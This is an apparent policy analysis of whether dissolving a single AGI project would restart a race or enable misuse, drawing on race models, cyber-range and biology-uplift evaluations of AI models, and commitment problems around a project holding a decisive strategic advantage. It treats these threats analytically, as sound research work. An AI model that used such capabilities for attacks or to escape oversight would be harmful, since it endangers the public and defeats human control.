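Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. More teams raise it, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, with µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. The three researchers were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', since a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

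### Equal heirs

If a government split a successful project evenly, none of the successors would have a lead. In the model with public capabilities, having no lead (∆ = 0) results in zero safety and certain disaster at any positive level of enmity. Disaster would not be certain in practice, because real companies have customers, regulators and employees who would object to abandoning safety, and the successors' capabilities would soon diverge. But the model suggests that an even split is a bad starting point.

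*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, finding that firms are more likely to deploy AI too early when their technology is similar. It also finds an opposite effect, in which firms hold back to learn from a rival's experience. Successors with the same model might hold back somewhat too, since one company's accident would reveal a lot about the others' products.

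Armstrong and colleagues briefly considered dividing teams on purpose. They thought it would be useful only in very specific situations, and only if the divided teams somehow couldn't remember each other's capabilities. Dissolving a successful AGI project would not meet that second condition, because former colleagues who had built the same AGI would remember each other's capabilities very well.

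An uneven split would be safer in this model, because with enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to choose full safety. But one successor would then have much of the power that the split was supposed to disperse.

Shared ownership is another option, because a company that owns part of its rival loses less when the rival wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a pledge by developers to share their winnings. With two teams, µ = 1 and public capabilities, its formula gives each team an expected payoff of 0.17 when enmity is 1 and 0.44 when enmity is 0.5. The payoff rises because losing hurts less and the winner takes more care. Both companies would therefore have reason to agree to such a deal before they knew who would win.

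Reducing enmity doesn't make teams any safer when they are exactly level, though. But if the leader is ahead by 0.1, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 10% to 20%, and cutting enmity to 0.1 raises it to 100%. Shares also compensate only for lost money. A government that fears a rival's army won't feel much safer if it receives dividends from the company that equips that army.

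Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the model predicts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it increased the participant's risk of losing their winnings, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe choices, in addition to attitudes to risk. However, participants risked only their own winnings, whereas an AGI disaster would also harm the rival.

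### Developers who can watch and respond

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, but real developers can speed up, slow down and react to one another, which changes some of the results.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing things like progress in alignment research, rises at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is above this threshold. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, a strategy of mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing forever is not. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

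Under the restrained strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader eventually pauses. Two level firms both pause, unless they are already too far above the threshold, in which case they race. So equal heirs could be well placed to restrain themselves, contrary to Armstrong's model, as long as the project had not got far ahead of safety research before it split. Faster safety progress also makes restraint easier to sustain, so the project has reason to do as much safety research as it can before it dissolves.

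The two models also differ on the effect of information. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong's model nobody can respond, so the runner-up mainly uses information to judge whether cutting corners might be worth the risk. Successors would compete for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model seems closer to their situation.

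Without trust, being able to observe a rival may still not be enough to stop a race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two laboratory heads at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In the paper's second model, stopping is permanent, and each firm worries that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or never stop. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

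More transparency can make things worse at moderate levels of trust, because each firm is tempted to wait to see the other stop first. Transparency helps again once firms can detect a stop very quickly. The successors of one project might trust each other more than American and Chinese laboratories do now, though a bitter break-up could change that.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that people overestimate the benefits of winning. If governments accepted this, they would have less reason to race after a dissolution. But they might not accept it, and the fear that a rival will race can be enough to make them race.

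### How much the number of developers matters

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the incentives. The model covers a "takeoff" from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slowing down gives safety research time to make each later step less dangerous. A lab therefore slows down only if another month of delay reduces the accumulated risk by more than a certain amount.

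That amount is r, the monthly discount rate, for an industry that acts together, and Nr + κ(N − 1)π for each of N racing labs. Here κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term reflects that a lab that speeds up is more likely to take the prize from its rivals.

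With three labs, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing lab will slow down only for a benefit of at least about 8.3% a month, 33 times what a coordinated industry would require.

| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, but no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
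| One speed limit for all three | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would race at that speed, so these figures are not forecasts. Comparing the rows is more useful than looking at any one number. Having two labs instead of four has a large effect, but removing the reward for speed has a much larger one.

Gan also assumes that each new lab brings its own compute. A government that split a project would be dividing a fixed supply, which is closer to the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In that model, dividing the same resources among more firms still shifts resources from safety to speed. Past a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

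Requiring successors to spend more on safety would help less than it seems. When all three labs in Gan's model have to spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, they respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. The model implies that the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

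Sharing research works much better. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model labs would slow to the coordinated pace. A break-up order could therefore require the successors to share all their research with each other. Gan warns that in practice labs publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Sharing only among the successors would give foreign rivals less access, but more organizations would hold secrets that a spy could steal.

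### What would be left to win

Gan's takeoff ends roughly where a successful project would begin, so these incentives apply to the successors only if there is another large prize to win after AGI. If there isn't, the successors' situation is closer to the table row with no prize for speed.

Superintelligence is the most obvious thing for successors to race for. The first to reach it might get a decisive strategic advantage, and successors might expect one even if they were wrong. If the original project had already built superintelligence, no successor could get there first, and giving each of them a copy would leave them less to race for.

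An article in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, argues that an AI race has no finish line and that dangerous capabilities would just keep accumulating. It also argues that AI knowledge leaks quickly to competitors and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let the first company keep its market. If so, being first would bring a company little commercial reward. The lack of a finish line doesn't make a military race less likely, however. Military power can always increase, so no competitor would reach a point where it had won and could stop.

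Competition for control of resources could also keep a race going if economies grow at different rates. Astral Codex Ten imagines AI making the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown by a factor about nine times China's (2.5^10 divided by 2^10). China could foresee this in the first year and might decide to race, or even to attack, while it still could. Plan A therefore limits the fastest growth to economic zones that everyone can monitor. The planners have also given some thought to what kind of auction should divide up the galaxies in the longer run.

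A treaty that divided some of these gains in advance would remove much of the incentive to race. Such a treaty would be easiest to agree on before anyone knew which successor was ahead.

### How long a monopoly would last

How much a project gives up by dissolving depends on how soon outsiders could build AGI anyway.

Followers are currently only months behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of overall capability. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The gap is wider for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that recent open models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In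 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the hacking gap at 6 to 7 months, using a later open model and a different set of tests.

These lags arose while followers could buy chips, read published research and train on the answers of the leader's models. A monopoly would try to stop all three, so its lead should last longer than a few months. The lags are a better guide to what would happen if the project were dissolved and the ban on training lifted. Well-funded outsiders might then catch up quickly, although they would first have to rebuild teams and data centres. In Gan's calibration, a four-month lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize by only about 1.35, so a follower that far behind would still have good reason to race.

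### Cheaper training

A monopoly that depends on a compute limit weakens as training needs less compute. Suppose an AGI needed 10^27 FLOP to train, which is MacAskill's proposed limit. If the compute required fell to a third each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, after ten years the same AGI would need 10^27 divided by 3^10 (59,049), or about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The table also shows a slower and a faster rate.

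| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after 5 years | FLOP needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^19 |

MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone own up to 16 H100 chips without declaring them. At half their maximum speed, those chips could do 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP in about 25 days, enough to train the AGI after ten years of threefold annual improvement, and no inspector would be looking for them. With sixfold annual improvement, the same chips could train it in about six months after only five years. A cluster this small might not have enough memory for the model, and no one knows whether either rate could continue for a decade. But the limit would have to be much lower to keep working.

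Progress outside the project might be much slower under a monopoly, because the project would employ many of the best researchers and keep their results secret. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A pointed out that Google openly published the transformer, the design OpenAI and Anthropic built their models on. If Google had kept it secret, its competitors might have needed years to find it.

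Outsiders would also lack the chips to test ideas at large scale. Another commenter claimed, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If this is true, and outsiders without large clusters would lose nine tenths of each year's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, they would need ten years to make as much progress as is now made in one. Over those ten years, the compute they needed would fall by a factor of 3 instead of 59,049. The true figure could be almost anywhere between the two, so estimates of how long a monopoly would last are very uncertain.

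The project's own progress creates a different danger, because its AGI might find far more efficient algorithms in a few years, and a single leak could then give outsiders all of them at once. Secrecy would not prevent a race between governments that already knew the algorithms. Someone else in the same discussion asked what would keep a deal stable if the US and Chinese governments both knew how to run superintelligence on modest hardware, since each could do it without the other noticing.

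### Hidden chips

Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's calculation that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that might stay hidden would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage.

That estimate depends on slow progress in algorithms, which Plan A deliberately holds back. If the compute needed for a given model fell by two-thirds each year, a country that hid 1.5% of its chips could, in a little under four years, do with those chips what once took all of them. It would still be some way from an intelligence explosion, but ten years looks optimistic if algorithms keep improving that fast.

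A single project might also face much more than 1.5%. Plan A can track nearly all chips only because China and the United States both let inspectors in. A coalition without China would have to worry about every chip that China owned or could make. It might slow China down by withholding chipmaking equipment, but it couldn't assume that its own ban had any effect there. Such a project would not have ended the international race, so dissolving it could not restart that race, though publishing its weights would speed it up.

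### Restarting, hastening, or neither

Dissolution would restart a race if it ended a monopoly that would otherwise have held. Such a monopoly would require inspectors to know where nearly all the chips were and progress outside the project to be slow. The government would also have to lift the ban, and the successors would have to be unable to check on each other and still see a large reward for being first. Splitting a worldwide project evenly into secretive companies or national programmes would probably meet these conditions.

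Dissolving the project hastens a race only if outsiders were going to build AGI anyway. If they needed eight more years, dissolving it now would bring the race forward by up to eight years, and dissolving it in the sixth year by no more than two. Dissolving therefore does less harm as the monopoly weakens. A project that expects to lose its monopoly would do better to dissolve shortly before then, with inspections and research-sharing already in place, than to wait until someone breaks the ban and the race starts without those measures. This does not apply to a project powerful enough to suppress rivals indefinitely, because its monopoly would not weaken.

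A government could also dissolve the project without restarting the race or spreading dangerous capabilities. It could keep a limit on new training runs for every successor, with inspections good enough that each believed the others were obeying. If the successors also had to share their research and part of their profits, they would have little to gain by breaking the limit. For this to last, the inspections would have to keep working as training became cheaper, and foreign governments would have to accept the same limit or lack the chips to exceed it.

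## Would wider access lead to catastrophic misuse?

Even if dissolving the project did not restart a race, it could give a dangerous capability to someone willing to use it. The risk depends largely on how many people get the capability and whether anyone can defend against it.

### Why numbers matter

Suppose n people or organizations hold an AGI, and each has the same independent chance, p, of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows the result when p is one in a million, a figure chosen for illustration.

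| Holders | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0005% |
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |

To keep the yearly risk below 1%, each of a million holders would need a p of about one in 100 million or less. With only five holders, each could have a p of 0.2%, which is 200,000 times higher. A regulator could plausibly vet five companies well enough to meet that limit, but nobody could vet a million strangers well enough to meet the one-in-100-million limit.

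### What the formula leaves out

Trying to cause a catastrophe is much easier than succeeding. Suppose one holder in a million tries each year, a tenth of those have the skill and materials, and defences stop 99% of the competent attempts. Each holder then has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the yearly risk from a million holders is 0.1%. With the same defences, a billion holders would raise that risk to 63%.

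A company that hosts a model can check its customers' requests for misuse, but it can't see what people do with copies on their own machines. Deterrence works best on companies and governments, which have something to lose and are easy to find, but it works badly on people who expect to die in an attack or remain anonymous.

The formula also assumes that holders succeed or fail independently, but they would all be using the same model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AGI can provide a method of attack that works. If it can, each holder has a one in 10,000 chance of using the method successfully; otherwise, nobody can succeed. The average p is still one in a million, but the chance of catastrophe with a million holders is now 1% instead of 63%. However, if the AGI can provide such a method, about 100 holders would succeed.

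Someone who downloads the weights also needs chips to run them. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models got further in simulated attacks the more computation they used, with no sign of levelling off, so rich attackers have an advantage. But an attempt can be cheap. The Decoder reports that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, though the models did not necessarily get equally far.

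### When better tools help the defender

If attackers and defenders both get better AI, either side could gain more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, changes with how much both sides invest. People often describe it as a fixed ratio, such as an attacker needing to spend $3 for every $1 the defender spends. In their example, a wall along half of a country's border is nearly useless because the attacker can go round it, so doubling the wall's length much more than doubles its value.

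Their model of hacking is similar. A system has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only flaws the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is A × (N − D)/N, as long as neither side has found them all. The middle column below shows the result for 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable if the defender repairs 30% of them |
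|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 25 | 42.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 65.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 70 |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because the two sides find different flaws, but later they help the defender, who by then has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the defender does even better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. That is mildly encouraging for dissolution, since attackers and defenders might well use the same model.

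The last column modifies their model, which assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find and that nobody writes new flaws in the meantime. If defenders repair less than half of what they find, the attacker keeps gaining until every flaw is known, and the advantage never shifts to the defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that companies benefit from the later stage only if they invest in defence.

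*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking whether AI favours attackers or defenders is probably not useful, because the goal is to push the balance towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for a government funding security research, but a project deciding whether to publish its weights needs to know whether defenders could cope.

### Missiles, viruses and persuasion

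Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce the turn towards defence:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every weak point.
- At lower levels of investment, there are gaps the attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and succeeds to some degree if it gets through at any of them.

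They think missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors get in one another's way and can't close every gap. If each interceptor stops its missile 90% of the time, ten missiles against ten interceptors means one hit on average and 1,000 against 1,000 means 100, so more investment on both sides helps the attacker.

They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but biology looks closer to missiles than to software, because nobody can patch the human body. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable AI might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker AI had designed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. Defences that work against many diseases, such as filtered air, could get closer to full coverage, but only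 once they are in nearly every building.

The second condition probably fails for persuasion too, because people don't have a finite list of flaws that can be repaired. But persuading one person is rarely a catastrophe, and a campaign large enough to cause one would be hard to hide. Rival campaigns might also partly cancel out. A single group whose AI is more persuasive than anyone else's could therefore be more dangerous than a million people who all have that AI, which is a reason to spread this capability more widely.

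### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

AI models do very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on whether this skill helps beginners do practical work.

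They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people assessing their samples did not know who had used AI.

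The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. That difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but even this narrowly missed statistical significance.

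The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they got, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps monitored.

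Some causes of the poor results might be temporary. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, which beginners could not recognize as wrong, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Other obstacles have less to do with the model. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it's easier to learn laboratory technique by watching someone. A terrorist would also have to obtain an equipped laboratory and the materials, which the organizers supplied.

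### Tests of AI as a hacker

The evidence on hacking is much more worrying. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results from a newer version of the same model in May. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved a harder range, which had stronger security and no planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

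| Range | Reported in 2026 | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
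| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Almost any criminal who has the model could afford an attack at that price.

These results don't show that AI can break into any well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no people watching for intruders. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access than AISI intended. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools or a skilled human partner might have improved the results.

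*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, is somewhat more reassuring. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. It scored 52% for evading detection, almost the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If models are getting better at breaking in faster than at evading detection, detection may remain useful for longer than prevention.

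Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He expected open-weight models to reach about the same level during 2027, because they follow the leading models closely. That would happen even if no AGI project were dissolved. A successful project could delay it only if its monopoly also covered models well below AGI.

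### What defenders gained from early access

A restricted release can help defenders by giving them a head start. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organizations so that they could find software flaws before attackers did. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month.

Repairing the flaws was much slower. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* reports that reviewers had confirmed 1,726 flaws as real and exploitable, but developers had released only 97 repairs. That is about 6%, far below the half that defenders need in the modified model above. However, this was after only one month, and Anthropic notes that the industry normally allows 90 days before making a flaw public, so that developers can repair it and users can update.

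The gains were uneven too. SecurityPal (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, released five times its usual number of repairs, and that Oracle fixed flaws several times faster. Open-source projects, which depend on volunteers, made only 75 repairs by its count. Early access therefore seems to help most in organizations that already have the staff to act on what the model finds.

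Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's figures. Security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic would not release the details. Five months into the programme, security company VulnCheck found that public records did not account for all 421 repairs Anthropic claimed, though it still considered such tools extremely valuable for finding flaws.

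In a two-week exercise, AISI staff also used several of the models to find and fix real weaknesses in AISI's own systems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is a small case, but it is better evidence of a benefit than a count of unrepaired flaws.

### How much this says about AGI

Hacking tests mainly show how quickly reassuring results go out of date. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. It would be unwise to assume that an AGI will fail at something just because current models do.

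The biology trial is an even poorer guide to what an AGI could do. By definition, an AGI would be at least as good a tutor as a human expert, so it should make fewer mistakes and catch more of the student's. It might also help trained biologists, who could do much more with good advice than the beginners in the trial. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

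The evidence is more useful for understanding obstacles outside the model. Attackers still have to get materials and learn to handle them, and defenders still have to persuade thousands of organizations to install software fixes. An AGI could reduce both obstacles, for instance by directing laboratory robots or testing fixes automatically. If it sped up attackers' work before defenders', current results would make wide access look safer than it was.

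### Five developers or everyone

Going from one developer to five regulated ones adds only four holders, so the direct risk of misuse barely changes. The larger risk is that someone steals a copy and publishes it. The table assumes that each guarded copy has a 1% chance of this each year, that a million people then use it, and that each user has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. It treats any leak as happening at the start of the year and ignores misuse by the original holders.

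| Arrangement | Chance of a public leak in a year | Chance of catastrophe in that year |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 1% | 0.6% |
| Five developers | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Copies for 20 governments | 18.2% | 11.5% |
| Published weights | Certain | 63% |

On these numbers, five developers are about five times as risky as one project, but still far safer than publishing the weights. They would be no riskier than the single project if regulation cut each developer's chance of a leak to 0.2%. So the misuse argument against splitting the project depends mostly on how good security is, and a government could improve security before the split.

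Each developer would also sell access to the public. Suppose 100 million customers use the hosted models, and refusals and monitoring stop 99.9% of the misuse that would otherwise cause a catastrophe. Using the same starting figure of one in a million, the yearly risk is 9.5%. Stopping 99.99% reduces it to 1%. A monopoly that served the same customers with the same safeguards would have the same risk, so this risk comes from wide access rather than from the number of developers. But five competitors might be tempted to refuse fewer requests to win customers.

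### Can widely held AI protect everyone?

Supporters of wide access reply that millions of honest users would also have the AGI and would use it to find and fix weaknesses. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and programmers fix them once they are known. One person's fix can protect everybody who installs it. Publishing the location of a minefield doesn't help its defenders in this way, because the army that laid it has little to learn from outsiders.

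Some attacks need to succeed only once to cause a catastrophe. If defences stop 99.9% of attempts and there are 1,000 attempts in a year, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. That risk is tolerable for most hacking, because a single success harms one organization, which can restore its systems from backups. But a single release of an engineered pathogen could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine. Some hacking could also do widespread harm with one success, such as an attack that disables many power grids running the same software.

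The reply is therefore convincing for capabilities where each failure does limited harm and people can learn from it, but weak for those where the first failure could kill millions, however many honest users there are. Published weights would include both kinds of capability, so the decision to publish has to depend on whether society could survive the most dangerous ones.

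## Can a promise to hand over be made binding?

Waiting to dissolve the project makes sense only if the project does dissolve later. As Forethought warns, a project far enough ahead of everyone else would give power back only if it chose to. Founders who want a handover therefore have to ensure in advance that the project will either still choose it or be unable to refuse.

### When a promise holds

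A promise to hand over raises a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a closely related case, in which the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI and wants to convince its rivals that it will not use that advantage to threaten their survival. The paper calls using the advantage this way "trampling".

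In this model, the leading state first signals its restraint, for instance with a public promise. The rival then decides whether to trust the promise or start a preventive war, in which each side loses c. If the rival trusts the promise, the leading state gets its advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive government gains V from using the advantage against the rival but incurs a penalty, m, for breaking its word, so it keeps the promise only if V ≤ m.

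The same condition applies to a handover if V is what the project's leaders gain by keeping control. Suppose control is worth 100 to them, and the penalty for breaking the promise is 120 because other members would stop supplying chips and close their markets. The leaders hand over because the penalty is larger than the gain. Now suppose the project succeeds, and superintelligence raises the value of control to 1,000 and lets the project make its own chips, which cuts the penalty to 20. The leaders then keep control.

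Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. Suppose a restrained government has a probability p of turning aggressive, and its rival would lose c by going to war and L by being trampled. The rival refrains from war only if p ≤ c/L. If c is 10 and L is 100, the rival can tolerate a 10% chance. If the chance were 3% a year, it would add up to just over 14% over five years, which is above that limit.

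This calculation assumes that the penalty is too small to deter the new government. A penalty larger than anyone's possible gain would deter whoever was in charge, but it is hard to think of one that large.

A government could realistically change for the worse. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%. Forethought prefers a project run by several governments partly because the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

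### The most a rising power can promise

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why states fight even when both would do better to divide whatever they are fighting over. One reason is that one side may be getting stronger. It would like to keep the peace by promising the other side a generous share in the future. But once it is strong, it will not accept less than it could take by force, so it can credibly promise only the rest. Knowing this, the other side may attack while it still has a chance of winning.

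If a project would win a conflict with probability p, and the conflict would destroy a fraction d of everything at stake, the project would get p(1 − d) of the total on average by fighting. It could credibly promise everyone else the remaining 1 − p(1 − d). The table uses invented figures.

| Stage | Project's chance of winning | Share destroyed by conflict | Most it can credibly promise others |
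|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 50% | 10% | 55% |
| With AGI | 80% | 10% | 28% |
| With superintelligence | 99% | 1% | 2% |

In Powell's model, peaceful bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the amount both sides would save by not fighting. For patient states, this happens when D(1 − d) > d, where D is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning and d is the share of the stakes that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20% of the stakes, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause one, but if it would destroy half, no increase is enough.

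If nobody believes a promise to hand over, it can cause trouble well before it is due. Even if the project's leaders were sincere, countries that make essential chip equipment might withhold it, or do something worse, because they expected to have no influence once the project succeeded.

Gradual shifts in power are safer than sudden ones. Powell describes a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that is a source of military strength. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, one side keeps conceding a little more and they never fight. This suggests that the project should hand over in small instalments. It could transfer chips or legal powers that way, but a complete copy of the weights transfers the whole capability at once. The model assumes that both sides could still fight, which may no longer be true when one of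 them has superintelligence.

The states in Powell's model care only about their own share, but real leaders might keep a promise because they think they should, or because they don't want to run the world. Patell and Guest note that a country might not want to rule as a tyrant if it could instead use AI to become richer and more inventive than its rivals, but they doubt that this would be enough to make a promise credible.

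### How a handover differs from a promise not to attack

A project can finish handing over its AGI, whereas it has to keep a promise not to attack for as long as it has the advantage. Once several recipients have the weights, enough chips to run them and people who understand them, they no longer have to trust the project to keep sharing, though the project might still attack them.

But a broken promise to hand over is harder to detect than an attack, which is usually obvious. A project that intends never to hand over can keep saying that it needs another year, so any penalty has to depend on a date or a test that the project can't reinterpret.

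Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gained from it. Voters might object more strongly to a broken handover promise if the project was keeping power from them too.

### Which costs make a promise believable

Patell and Guest describe four kinds of cost that can back a promise. Two of these, sunk costs (paid immediately) and instalment costs (paid later), don't make a promise of restraint credible, because the state pays them whether or not it keeps its word. A project could spend billions on an office to plan the handover, but the money would be gone whether or not the project then handed over. An ambitious leader might be especially willing to spend it, since he would have the most to gain from being left alone until the project succeeded.

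The other two kinds depend on what the state does. A state can tie its hands, usually with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Or it can take on a reducible cost, which works like a deposit that the state gets back if it behaves well. A deposit doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval, but it has to be worth more than the power it is meant to restrain.

One proposed way to make a promise binding is escrow, in which a third party holds a deposit from the state making the promise. If the state gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can behave until then and attack afterwards, so the proposal is to deposit something that could stay in escrow indefinitely, such as computer chips. For example, the United States could keep many of its chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

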